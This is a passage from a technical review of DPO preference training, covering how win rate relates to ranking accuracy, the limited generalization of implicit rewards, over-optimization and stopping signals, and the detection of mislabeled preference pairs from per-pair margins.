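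Zhang and Ranganath (2025) generalized this argument in *Preference learning made easy*. They set two requirements for evaluating a model against a rival using preference data alone. First, if the model and its rival each always write one fixed response, the model's score should increase with the probability that raters prefer its response. Second, the evaluation should weight each response by how often the model or rival writes it, and each prompt by how often it occurs. They proved that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both requirements. Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy fail the second because they give a pair full weight even if the model would almost never produce either response. A weakness of win rate is that it depends on which rival and judge the developer picks.

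Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate together while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one epoch. At each checkpoint, a GPT-4 judge compared 500 of the model's responses to training prompts with the reference model's responses. Both measures rose while the model's weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved farther away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

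They found a similar pattern across nine models trained with different strengths of the reference term in the loss. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. With 500 comparisons, the sampling error of a win rate is about 2 points. All of these models were versions of Pythia 2.8B, so the exact turning point may not carry over to other models.

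Yang and colleagues also offer evidence on whether order matters. They proposed constrained preference optimization, which subtracts an extra amount from each margin before computing the loss, so that training keeps increasing the margins of pairs that have improved but are still in the wrong order. It left fewer such pairs than DPO when both started from reference models deliberately made worse by SFT on rejected responses. It also had length-controlled win rates of 24 to 28 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 15 to 17 percent for DPO.

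With the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference, the difference was much smaller (26.6 against 25.1 percent), although that model also ranked nearly half of the pairs wrongly. They then tried a simpler change, treating each wrongly ranked pair as if the reference model found both responses equally likely. The loss for such a pair drops below 0.693 only when the trained model makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. This version had a win rate of 23.9 percent, against 34.0 percent for constrained preference optimization under the same, newer judge. Training the model to rank the responses correctly apparently doesn't fully explain the improvement.

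Even when a better third response is possible, DPO may not find it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the loss contains no direct signal to make a good response more likely if that response is missing from the pairs. The paper's theorem that the likelihood of such a response does not change at all can't describe real networks, where probability clearly moves to responses outside the data. But nothing in the loss ensures that those responses are good.

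High accuracy can accompany a worse model even when the best response appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves this with three responses and a model with one adjustable parameter. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each response the same probability, so the average reward is 1. Raising the middle response's score lowers the best one's by the same amount. Suppose also that, of 100 correctly labeled pairs, 90 compare the middle response with the worst, five compare the best with the worst, and five compare the best with the middle.

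In a one-parameter example with a beta of 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the best, middle and worst responses have probabilities of about 0.03, 0.82 and 0.15. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are then both 90 percent, but the average reward has fallen to 0.88. Language models have billions of parameters, but they also have vastly more responses to rank, so improving the order of common pairs can still disturb the order of others.

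### Do margins carry over to new pairs?

Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO paper left open how well DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with training on an explicit reward function. Lin, Seto and colleagues (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, 2024) tested this by comparing reward accuracy after DPO with the accuracy of separately trained reward models. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or conversations from Chatbot Arena, then tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

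Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data, both kinds of reward were higher for the chosen response in 77 percent of held-out pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, accuracy was 63 percent for the implicit reward and 66 percent for the explicit reward model. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a fairly poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data under either method, and the implicit reward has a modest additional disadvantage. It was less accurate in over 90 percent of the comparisons on other datasets. The exceptions included Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena, which did slightly better with the implicit reward on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset.

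Lin and colleagues also tested one change at a time and found that the implicit reward did worse on new responses to familiar kinds of prompts, and on news articles after training on Reddit summaries. This matters in iterative DPO, where developers use a reward to label the model's latest responses and then train on them. After two rounds with Gemma 2B, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9 percent with explicit rewards and 11.1 percent with implicit ones.

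The size of a margin is even less informative than its sign. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared the margins of Llama-3.2-3B with the differences between the two responses' UltraFeedback scores. Several DPO variants ranked 71 to 72 percent of test pairs correctly, but their margins correlated with the score differences at only 0.29 to 0.34. Even supplying the true score differences during training gave a correlation of only 0.34. A pair with a margin of 4.0 therefore doesn't necessarily have a clearer winner than a pair with a margin of 1.0.

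### Preferences tied to particular words

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the implicit reward generalizes worse than an explicit reward model because it depends more on the exact tokens in a response. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the whole response, so training that raises the score of "Yes" also tends to raise the score of "Sure", which has a similar embedding. The implicit reward is a sum of changes in token log-probabilities, so raising the probability of "Yes" can lower the reward for "Sure".

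In the clearest case, answers are one token long and hidden embeddings are fixed, so training changes only the unembedding vectors. Training on a pair in which "Yes" is preferred to "No" then changes only those two tokens' vectors. The scores of "Sure" and "Never" stay the same, so their log-probabilities shift by equal amounts and the margin between them remains zero. Razin, Lin and colleagues proved that reward accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50 percent in this setting, however long training continues. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if their embeddings reflect their meaning.

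For longer responses, the effect of training on one pair on a new response is a weighted sum of inner products between hidden embeddings, as in the theorem behind the CHES score. In the chosen response's part of the sum, the weight is positive when the two tokens are identical, but it can be negative when they are different tokens that would fit the same context. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

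The researchers tested this prediction with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, using four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. After training, the implicit reward ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, its accuracy fell to about 2 percent, far below chance, so the model now favored paraphrases of disagreement. Explicit reward models scored 100 percent on the paraphrases. The results are averages over four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

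The effect was weaker on ordinary preference data. The next table gives average accuracies, in percent, for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
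| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The RewardMATH results show that accuracy on held-out pairs can be misleading. The implicit reward was 97 percent accurate on held-out pairs but close to guessing on mathematics problems from another source. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so superficial features of the wording could have distinguished chosen from rejected responses equally well in both.

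The two studies' results differ in places. Lin and colleagues found no overall difference on held-out pairs from the training dataset, whereas Razin, Lin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. Results on reasoning also differ. The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code in the table, but when Lin and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark, the implicit reward scored 72 percent and the explicit reward model 83 percent. Different models and training settings could explain these differences. The evidence for dependence on particular tokens is strong, but it doesn't show that an explicit reward model will be more accurate on every new kind of data.

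### Recognizing a good answer without being able to write one

Even when the margin generalizes well to new pairs, the model may not write the preferred kind of response. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on graphs (points joined by lines). The chosen responses were Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point once and return to the start, and the rejected responses were routes that did not. Reward accuracy was 100 percent on the training pairs and 99.3 percent on the test pairs, but when asked to write a cycle, the model did not produce a correct one for any graph in either set.

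A model can give every correct answer a higher implicit reward than every incorrect one and still rarely write a correct answer, because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model. Training can raise the reward of every correct answer at least δ above that of every incorrect one without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than e^(δ/β). With a β of 0.1 and a δ of 1.0, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts, the trained model could reach this margin on every pair and still write a correct answer only once in about 45 billion attempts.

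## Can the curves show that training has gone on too long?

Training "too long" can refer to any of three problems in preference training. One is memorization, in which the model ranks the training pairs almost perfectly because it has seen them before. Another is overfitting, in which the loss on held-out pairs rises. The most serious is over-optimization, in which the training objective keeps improving while the model's responses get worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimization as the range in which raising a proxy reward lowers the true reward. In DPO, the proxy is the implicit reward.

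| Condition | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Memorized rankings | Training loss far below held-out loss at the same step, with training reward accuracy near 100 percent |
| Memorized text | The model completes training examples almost word for word |
| Overfitting | Rising loss on held-out pairs |
| Over-optimization | Worse scores for the model's own responses while the loss or margin improves |

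Only the memorized rankings and the overfitting are visible in the standard curves.

DPO can rank every training pair correctly while making every chosen response less likely, so perfect accuracy on the training pairs is poor evidence that the model will reproduce them. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested for reproduction directly in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They trained Gemma 2B and 7B on synthetic Python programs with identity preference optimization, then gave each model the beginning of a training example. They counted the example as memorized if the model's continuation was a near-copy of the original but a control model that had not trained on the example did not produce a near-copy.

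The two models had memorized 18.2 and 19.5 percent of the examples. When the same examples were used only to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, the final model had memorized 0.9 percent. That final model was Gemini Nano-1, so the training method isn't the only difference. The rate also depends heavily on the data. On a second set of programs, a model trained with identity preference optimization memorized only 0.6 percent. A developer concerned about privacy has reason to watch the chosen log-probability on training pairs, because a response that the model can reproduce must have a fairly high probability at nearly every token.

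Overfitting is easy to see in the held-out loss, but its effect on the model's responses is hard to judge. Suppose 78 of 100 held-out pairs have a margin of +1.45 and the other 22 have a margin of −0.825. The mean loss is 0.43. If further training multiplies every margin by four, the loss rises to 0.74, although no pair has changed order and reward accuracy is still 78 percent. The model has become overconfident in predicting what raters prefer. The held-out pairs don't show whether the model's own responses have become better or worse, because they contain other responses.

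### Perfect training accuracy with better chat scores

A model can memorize its training rankings without getting worse at chat. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback. After one epoch, its accuracy on the training pairs was perfect, but to their surprise, chat quality did not suffer. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.64 after SFT to 7.00 after one epoch of DPO. The final model, which had three epochs of DPO, scored 7.34. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 90.6 percent, against 86.1 percent after one epoch.

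The Zephyr log discussed in the first section comes from this final model. The model's held-out loss rose after the first epoch, but stopping there would probably have produced a weaker chat model.

The result depended on the SFT stage. When Tunstall and colleagues ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the chat scores worse. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that longer SFT makes other responses lose probability faster during DPO. GPT-4 both labeled the UltraFeedback pairs and judged the benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favor models trained on its own output. They also did not test safety. Their observation is good evidence that perfect training accuracy is no reason to stop training, but weaker evidence that three epochs did no damage.

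### Quality rises and then falls with distance from the reference model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimization by comparing response quality with drift. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR for one epoch, using DPO, identity preference optimization and SLiC, which replaces the DPO loss with one that reaches zero at a fixed margin. They tried seven values of beta for each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's and plotted the win rates against the KL divergence from the reference model.

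With all three methods, win rates rose with divergence and then fell. Most of the 6.9B runs with a low beta, which allows more drift, reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse as divergence kept growing. Repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the early decline, because the model had not yet seen three quarters of the data. The 1B model drifted farthest and began to decline almost immediately, whereas the 6.9B model showed little or no decline with identity preference optimization.

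A formula from earlier research on reward models fits these win rates well:

gain in quality = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the model and method. If quality is measured as a gain over the starting model, the formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. But the researchers estimated the constants from the win rates, so the formula can't locate the peak until someone has judged some responses. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

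They also checked whether the usual training metrics could replace the judge. Reward accuracy correlated little or not at all with win rate for DPO and SLiC. It correlated weakly for identity preference optimization, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative.

The chosen reward was more useful. After SFT on the chosen responses, the average fall in their log-probability approximates KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), as explained earlier. This KL runs in the opposite direction from the one in the formula, and estimating it requires no generated text. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rates against this estimate on held-out data, they found the same rise and fall. A falling chosen log-probability therefore accompanied improvement at first and deterioration later. They conclude that the fall is necessary for improvement. That is too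 strong a conclusion to draw from a correlation, but their results do show that a fall alone is no reason to stop training.

Part of the decline may come from models exaggerating simple features such as length. The length of a model's summaries predicted their implicit rewards much better in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and better in runs that stayed close to the reference model. But adding a length penalty did not remove the over-optimization, so the models must have been exploiting something else as well.

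Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a more general explanation. For a small margin m, the DPO loss is approximately

−log σ(m) ≈ ln 2 − m/2 + m²/8

The middle term rewards a wider margin and the last term restrains it. If the pairs are samples from the current model, the last term acts like a penalty on KL divergence. But DPO normally trains on a fixed dataset. Once the model has moved away from that data, the last term still restrains the margins on the old pairs, but not what the model now writes. This would also explain why the problem doesn't show in the curves, which are computed on the same kind of pairs.

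### Newer tests

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for up to two epochs. With a beta of 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. Adding an SFT loss or a length penalty did not prevent the decline. The same reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so the decline can't be due to a difference between the preferences used for labeling and those used for judging. That explanation remained possible in the earlier study, where people labeled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

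*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tracked four models over several epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback. Three had 7 or 8 billion parameters and one had 34 billion. Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared each checkpoint's answers to 805 prompts with the starting model's. Win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best, and win rates tended to be higher when held-out loss was higher.

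Barla and colleagues report these results to motivate their own method, PEPO, which trains several models on separate parts of the data and favors responses to which all of them assign high probability. PEPO's win rate leveled off instead of dropping. This might mean that DPO's late decline comes from fitting peculiarities of individual pairs, which requiring the models to agree would filter out. But each PEPO model trains on only its share of the pairs, so it takes fewer training steps per epoch than the DPO model. Some of PEPO's stability may come from less training.

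The number of epochs is a poor guide to when to stop. The best Zephyr model trained for three epochs, whereas the best checkpoints in the low-beta experiments came well before the end of the first. Zephyr used a beta of 0.1 and a very low learning rate. Barla and colleagues used the same beta, but their learning rate was 20 times higher and they trained only a small set of added parameters. Lambert suggests managing the trade-off by fixing the KL distance, which would at least put runs with different settings on a common scale.

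### The best results come from the middle of the range

If drift helps at first and harms later, the best model should have neither the highest chosen likelihood nor the widest gap between chosen and rejected likelihoods. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two Cohere Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The study used DPO, identity preference optimization and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, with six settings for each. Each run trained for at most one epoch on either UltraFeedback or a proprietary dataset of over 100,000 pairs.

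During training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs. They also had the models answer 433 prompts, which included coding tasks, reasoning problems and requests for a certain length. A closed reward model scored each answer and a rival model's answer to the same prompt, and the researchers converted the scores into a win probability:

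win probability = σ(score of the model's answer − score of the rival's answer)

Unlike a win rate, this measure counts partial wins. An answer that scores one point more than its rival counts as 0.73 of a win, and one that scores one point less counts as 0.27.

A higher chosen likelihood did not consistently improve the win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The relationship was curved, and a quadratic fit had 24 percent less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26 percent less for the 35B model. Results were similar against GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models.

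A wide gap between the chosen and rejected likelihoods did not guarantee good answers either. The DPO and identity preference optimization runs with excessively large gaps got worse, especially after 1,000 steps, about halfway through UltraFeedback at their batch size. When the researchers plotted win probability against both likelihoods, the best checkpoint was often in the middle range rather than among those with the highest chosen likelihood and the lowest rejected likelihood. Which of several hundred checkpoints scores best depends partly on luck, particularly with only 433 prompts, but the decline at large gaps appeared across whole runs.

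Response length doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Its correlation with the chosen likelihood was −0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B one, and neither was statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to diversity. Models with a lower chosen likelihood used a wider range of phrases across their answers, which seemed to help on the varied prompts up to a point. But on two sets of trivia-style questions, models with a higher chosen likelihood answered more accurately, and this held when GPT-4o judged correctness instead of a word-matching score. When to stop training therefore depends on what the model is for. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its chat scores could lose some factual accuracy without noticing.

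They also added an SFT loss on the chosen responses to DPO, testing four weights and three values of beta. When the term barely changed the chosen likelihood, answer quality barely changed either. When it raised the likelihood, the model could end up above the best range. They concluded that the term can adjust the likelihood but doesn't protect against over-optimization. Nguyen and colleagues' later findings on TL;DR agree with this.

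### Two warning signs in the next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues looked for signs that a falling likelihood had stopped being useful. They recorded the model's ten most likely next tokens and calculated the tokens' total probability and the entropy of the distribution over them, −Σ p · log₂ p. The entropy is high when the probabilities are similar and low when one token dominates.

For DPO and identity preference optimization, entropy first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. A simplified case with two possible tokens shows why. Suppose the token from the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.9 and the alternative has 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. As training lowers the chosen response's likelihood, the two tokens become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The model now varies its wording more,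 which may be an improvement if both tokens are reasonable. If training continues until the two probabilities are reversed, the entropy falls back to 0.47 bits, but the model now strongly favors a token that raters never endorsed.

The squeezing effect would also produce falling entropy, since it moves probability to whichever token is already most likely. Shi and colleagues observed that the models' answers kept becoming more varied overall after entropy began to fall. They suggest that the added variety increasingly came from irrelevant or nonsensical tokens.

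One proposal is to stop training when entropy drops below a threshold. The example suggests that this could go wrong, because entropy is the same at the beginning, when the model favors the chosen token, as at the end, when it favors the alternative. Waiting for a sustained fall in entropy from its peak would be safer, although it means training slightly past the best point before recognizing it, then going back to a saved checkpoint.

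In the hinge-loss runs, by contrast, entropy among the top ten tokens kept rising while their total probability shrank, and the answers got worse. Probability was shifting to the many thousands of less likely tokens, most of which make no sense in a given context. If the chance of sampling a token from outside the top ten rises from 0.1 to 1 percent at each step, the chance that a 300-token response contains at least one rises from 26 to 95 percent. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer.

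Those figures assume sampling from the full distribution. For their evaluation, Shi and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 75 percent of the probability, at a temperature that made likely tokens even more likely. A token outside the top ten could appear only where the distribution had become very flat, so they would have missed a small shift of probability to such tokens. That shift could matter more for a developer who samples less conservatively.

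The two signs complement each other, since entropy alone would not have shown the decline in the hinge-loss runs. But the evidence for both is only that their curves turned or fell at around the same time as win probability. Shi and colleagues call them strong predictors but do not report how often they gave false alarms or how far their turning points were from the best checkpoint. They also did not test early stopping.

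The reward model used as the judge is another weakness. It ranked first on RewardBench, but it was closed, as were the 433 prompts and the 7B model, so other researchers can't reproduce the measurements exactly. Any bias the reward model has toward a particular style would shift the apparent peak. People or a different judge might rate an earlier or later checkpoint highest.

### Stopping without generating text

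Held-out loss is the most obvious stopping rule, but it can stop training too early or too late. In Barla and colleagues' runs, better checkpoints had losses above the minimum. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, win rate fell while the test loss was still improving, and most wrongly ranked pairs were still uncorrected when the loss reached its minimum.

The held-out chosen reward has better support as a measure of drift. A developer could do one long run, save checkpoints, judge the responses from each, and note how many nats of log-probability the held-out chosen responses had lost at the best checkpoint. Later runs with the same model, data and method could stop after about the same loss. Because the limit is in nats, it might carry over to runs with other betas. The fall does not estimate the KL divergence if the model had no SFT on the chosen responses, as with Zephyr, whose SFT data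 came from a different dataset. The limit could still work as an empirical rule, but there would be less reason to expect it to transfer.

A universal limit is unlikely. Aouad and colleagues studied how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support when developers train an explicit reward model. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More divergence stops helping once K reaches roughly log(pM), and ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit by only 2.3 nats. The theory treats rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution, and neither the theory nor its supporting experiments cover DPO. Still, the theory suggests that a stopping point found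 on one dataset may be wrong for a much larger or smaller one.

Nguyen and colleagues' method builds a similar brake into the loss. They multiply each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' probability ratios, e^(Δ_w + Δ_l), up to a maximum, where Δ_w and Δ_l are again the changes in the two log-probabilities. In the three-pair example from the first section, pair C's changes cancel out, so its weight is 1. Pair B's add up to −20 nats, for a weight of about two billionths, and pair A's weight is around 10⁻³⁰. Pairs whose responses have both become much less likely therefore stop affecting the model.

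With a beta of 0.01, the method kept the KL divergence at around 30 nats and prevented the decline seen with DPO. On Anthropic-HH with a beta of 0.05, its win rate against the chosen responses was 74.0 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for DPO. These results are encouraging for stopping based on log-probabilities alone, but the weights also change which pairs the model learns from early in training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stopping.

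Entropy and top-ten probability take little extra computation, because the calculation that gives a held-out response's log-probability already produces the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position. However, Shi and colleagues present entropy as a measure of the model's outputs, and entropy on fixed responses might turn at a different step. Until someone tests the two measures as stopping rules, a turn in either curve is a better reason to examine the model's responses than to end the run.

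Developers could probably check responses for win rate during training without adding much time, although Barla and colleagues argue that they can't. In their experiments, an epoch of training on an 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours. Generating and judging answers to all 805 prompts took about 30 minutes on one processor, even with PEPO, which generates text more slowly than a single model. One check per epoch would add about 14 percent to the training time. A low-beta run might peak within its first epoch, so it could use more frequent checks on fewer prompts.

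## Can per-example margins find bad preference data?

The curves discussed so far average over many pairs, but the trainer also computes a margin for each pair. A developer who saves these margins can look for pairs that the model keeps ranking against their labels. In some of those pairs, the rater or the software will have marked the wrong response as chosen.

The idea comes from classification, where each example has a single label. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) tracked the probability that a classifier gave to each example's label during training, then mapped the examples by the mean and standard deviation of that probability. Easy-to-learn examples have a high mean and hard-to-learn examples have a low one, both with little variation, while ambiguous examples vary a lot. On four datasets, hard-to-learn examples were often data errors, whereas ambiguous ones helped the classifier perform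 well.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) uses the classifier's raw scores instead. In each epoch, it subtracts the highest score of any other label from the assigned label's score, then averages the result over epochs. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "bird", the classifier learns from other dog photographs to score it as a dog, so its average is very negative. The method adds threshold samples, which are fake examples that behave like mislabeled ones, and flags real examples with averages as low as theirs. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) used both kinds of measure with decision trees, so the approach is not specific to neural networks.

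### From labels to pairs

A preference pair is a binary classification example whose label is the response recorded as better. The DPO margin is the recorded label's score minus the other label's score, so its average over checkpoints is the area under the margin. Cartography tracks the probability of the recorded label, which is σ(margin).

The table shows margins at five checkpoints for four invented held-out pairs. The last column uses the "learned step" from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is the point after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4.

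| Pair | Margins | Mean margin | Mean probability | Standard deviation | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 1st checkpoint |
| E | −0.5, −1.0, −1.5, −2.0, −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | never |
| F | −0.8, −0.6, 0, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 4th checkpoint |
| G | 0.9, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1, −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.14 | never |

Both older measures separate D from E. They are less good at separating F, which the model learns late, from G, which it never settles on. F and G have the same mean margin, and F has the higher standard deviation even though G is the one that fluctuates. The learned step separates them because it depends on the order of the values.

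Gao and colleagues computed learned steps for 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs in 40 training runs, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and different samples of the training data. The models learned the pairs in a very consistent order. Computing learned steps requires an evaluation after every update, but they found that a pair's final held-out loss, which takes less compute, gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. The per-pair margin therefore ranks pairs consistently, but that ranking does not necessarily reflect label quality.

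Margins are also more useful if the developer records them before the model has trained on the pair, or trains the model on half of the data and scores the other half. The Zephyr model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly after one epoch, so by then even a pair with a flipped label would have had a positive margin.

### What else makes a margin low

A flipped label would produce E's pattern, but so would a correct label on a pair that the model can't yet rank correctly. Suppose the rejected response is a fluent proof with one wrong step and the chosen response is a clumsy but correct one. A model that has mostly learned to rank fluent writing higher will rank this pair against its label throughout training. Nobody could distinguish this pair from one with a flipped label by the margin alone.

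An ambiguous pair should have a margin near zero, because an even split among raters gives no reason to change the gap between the two log-probabilities. Small updates from other pairs can then change the margin's sign, so it may fluctuate like G's.

Length can also make a margin negative. If every token loses 0.1 nats, as in the earlier length example, and the chosen response is 300 tokens longer than the rejected one, the margin is −3.0 at a beta of 0.1. The per-token margin would be zero, which would show that length caused the negative value. But length and quality are often related, so normalizing by length may also remove information about quality.

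### How flipped labels change the margins

At the start of training, every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. If a share ε of the labels in a group of similar pairs are flipped, the correct labels push the model one way and the flipped labels push it the other, so the net push is proportional to 1 − 2ε. This push is 80 percent as strong as with clean labels when 10 percent of labels are flipped, and 40 percent as strong when 30 percent are flipped. The model still moves in the majority's direction, which makes the margins of the flipped pairs negative.

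Flipped pairs then gain influence. When correct pairs reach a margin of 3.0 and flipped ones −3.0, each flipped pair has about 20 times the weight of a correct pair in the gradient. If the model cannot distinguish the two kinds, their gradients cancel when the correct pairs' margin reaches log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.2 at a flip rate ε of 10 percent and 0.85 at 30 percent. With further training, the model can memorize individual flipped pairs and their margins will rise, so a flipped pair can also look like F.

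*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a loss meant to prevent this by making a pair's influence fall back toward zero as the pair becomes more extreme. The paper proves that none of the DPO variants it analyzed, including some designed for noisy data, has this property. A model trained with Hölder-DPO should approximate the clean data, and mislabeled pairs should stand out by their low likelihood.

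*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) develops a theory of early training, before the loss has fallen far, for DPO, identity preference optimization and SLiC. Its model assumes that examples form two clusters in the embedding space, each with a different preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and well separated, reward accuracy on new pairs stays close to perfect until the flip rate ε approaches 50 percent. For less separated clusters, the number of pairs needed to keep errors low grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is 1 for clean labels, about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 6 at 30 percent and 25 at 40 percent.

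They tested the theory by flipping between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in Anthropic's datasets of statements about how an AI model might behave. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean embeddings of the two sides were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions", and test accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the first behavior. On the second, the distance was 3.3 for a smaller Llama model and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned 8B model, and the models with larger distances withstood flips better.

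The same separation should help find flipped labels. A flipped pair clearly contradicts similar pairs if the model represents the two kinds of response very differently. If the model hardly distinguishes them, many correct pairs will also have negative margins. However, Im and Li did not test detection.

### The most that one label can reveal

Even a perfect model of raters could not find every flipped label, because raters sometimes honestly prefer the less popular response. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out the limit under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Suppose a developer knows a pair's true margin d and has to decide from one label whether someone flipped it. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible rule is wrong with probability

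1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The probability that a label is flipped is 27 percent at a true margin of 1.0, 12 percent at 2.0 and 5 percent at 3.0. Recovering all the flipped labels in a dataset of n pairs would require margins on the order of log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs. By comparison, the mean held-out margin in the Zephyr run was 3.8.

Flipped labels are usually the minority, which makes the task harder. If a label contradicts the true preference by a margin of d, the odds that someone flipped it are

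[ε / (1 − ε)] · e^d

A flip is more likely than honest disagreement only when d exceeds 2.2 at a flip rate of 10 percent, or 4.6 at a flip rate of 1 percent. These thresholds apply to true margins, and flipped labels shrink the margins a model learns, so a developer can't simply use −2.2 as a cutoff in a training log.

### Base rates decide what to do with flagged pairs

A rule that catches most errors can still flag more good pairs than bad ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and a rule flags 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the other 900. It flags 80 flipped pairs and 90 good ones, so only 47 percent of the flagged pairs are bad. The next table compares what the developer could do with those 170 pairs.

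| Action | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Drop them | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Swap their labels | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% |
| Have people correct them | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |

Dropping the flagged pairs removes most of the errors but also removes 90 good pairs. Swapping the labels of all the flagged pairs makes the dataset worse, because it corrects 80 labels and spoils 90. Automatic swapping helps only if more than half of the flagged pairs are mislabeled. The last row assumes that the people checking the pairs make no mistakes.

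The result depends heavily on the flip rate, which developers rarely know. With the same rule, about 10 percent of the flagged pairs would be bad at a flip rate of 1.4 percent, but 88 percent would be bad at 48 percent. Those flip rates are the lowest and highest that Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated for five public datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a tool that flags likely label errors. It flagged 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 percent of HelpSteer, 6.1 percent of UltraFeedback, 39.0 percent of HH-RLHF and 47.8 percent of Stanford Human Preferences.

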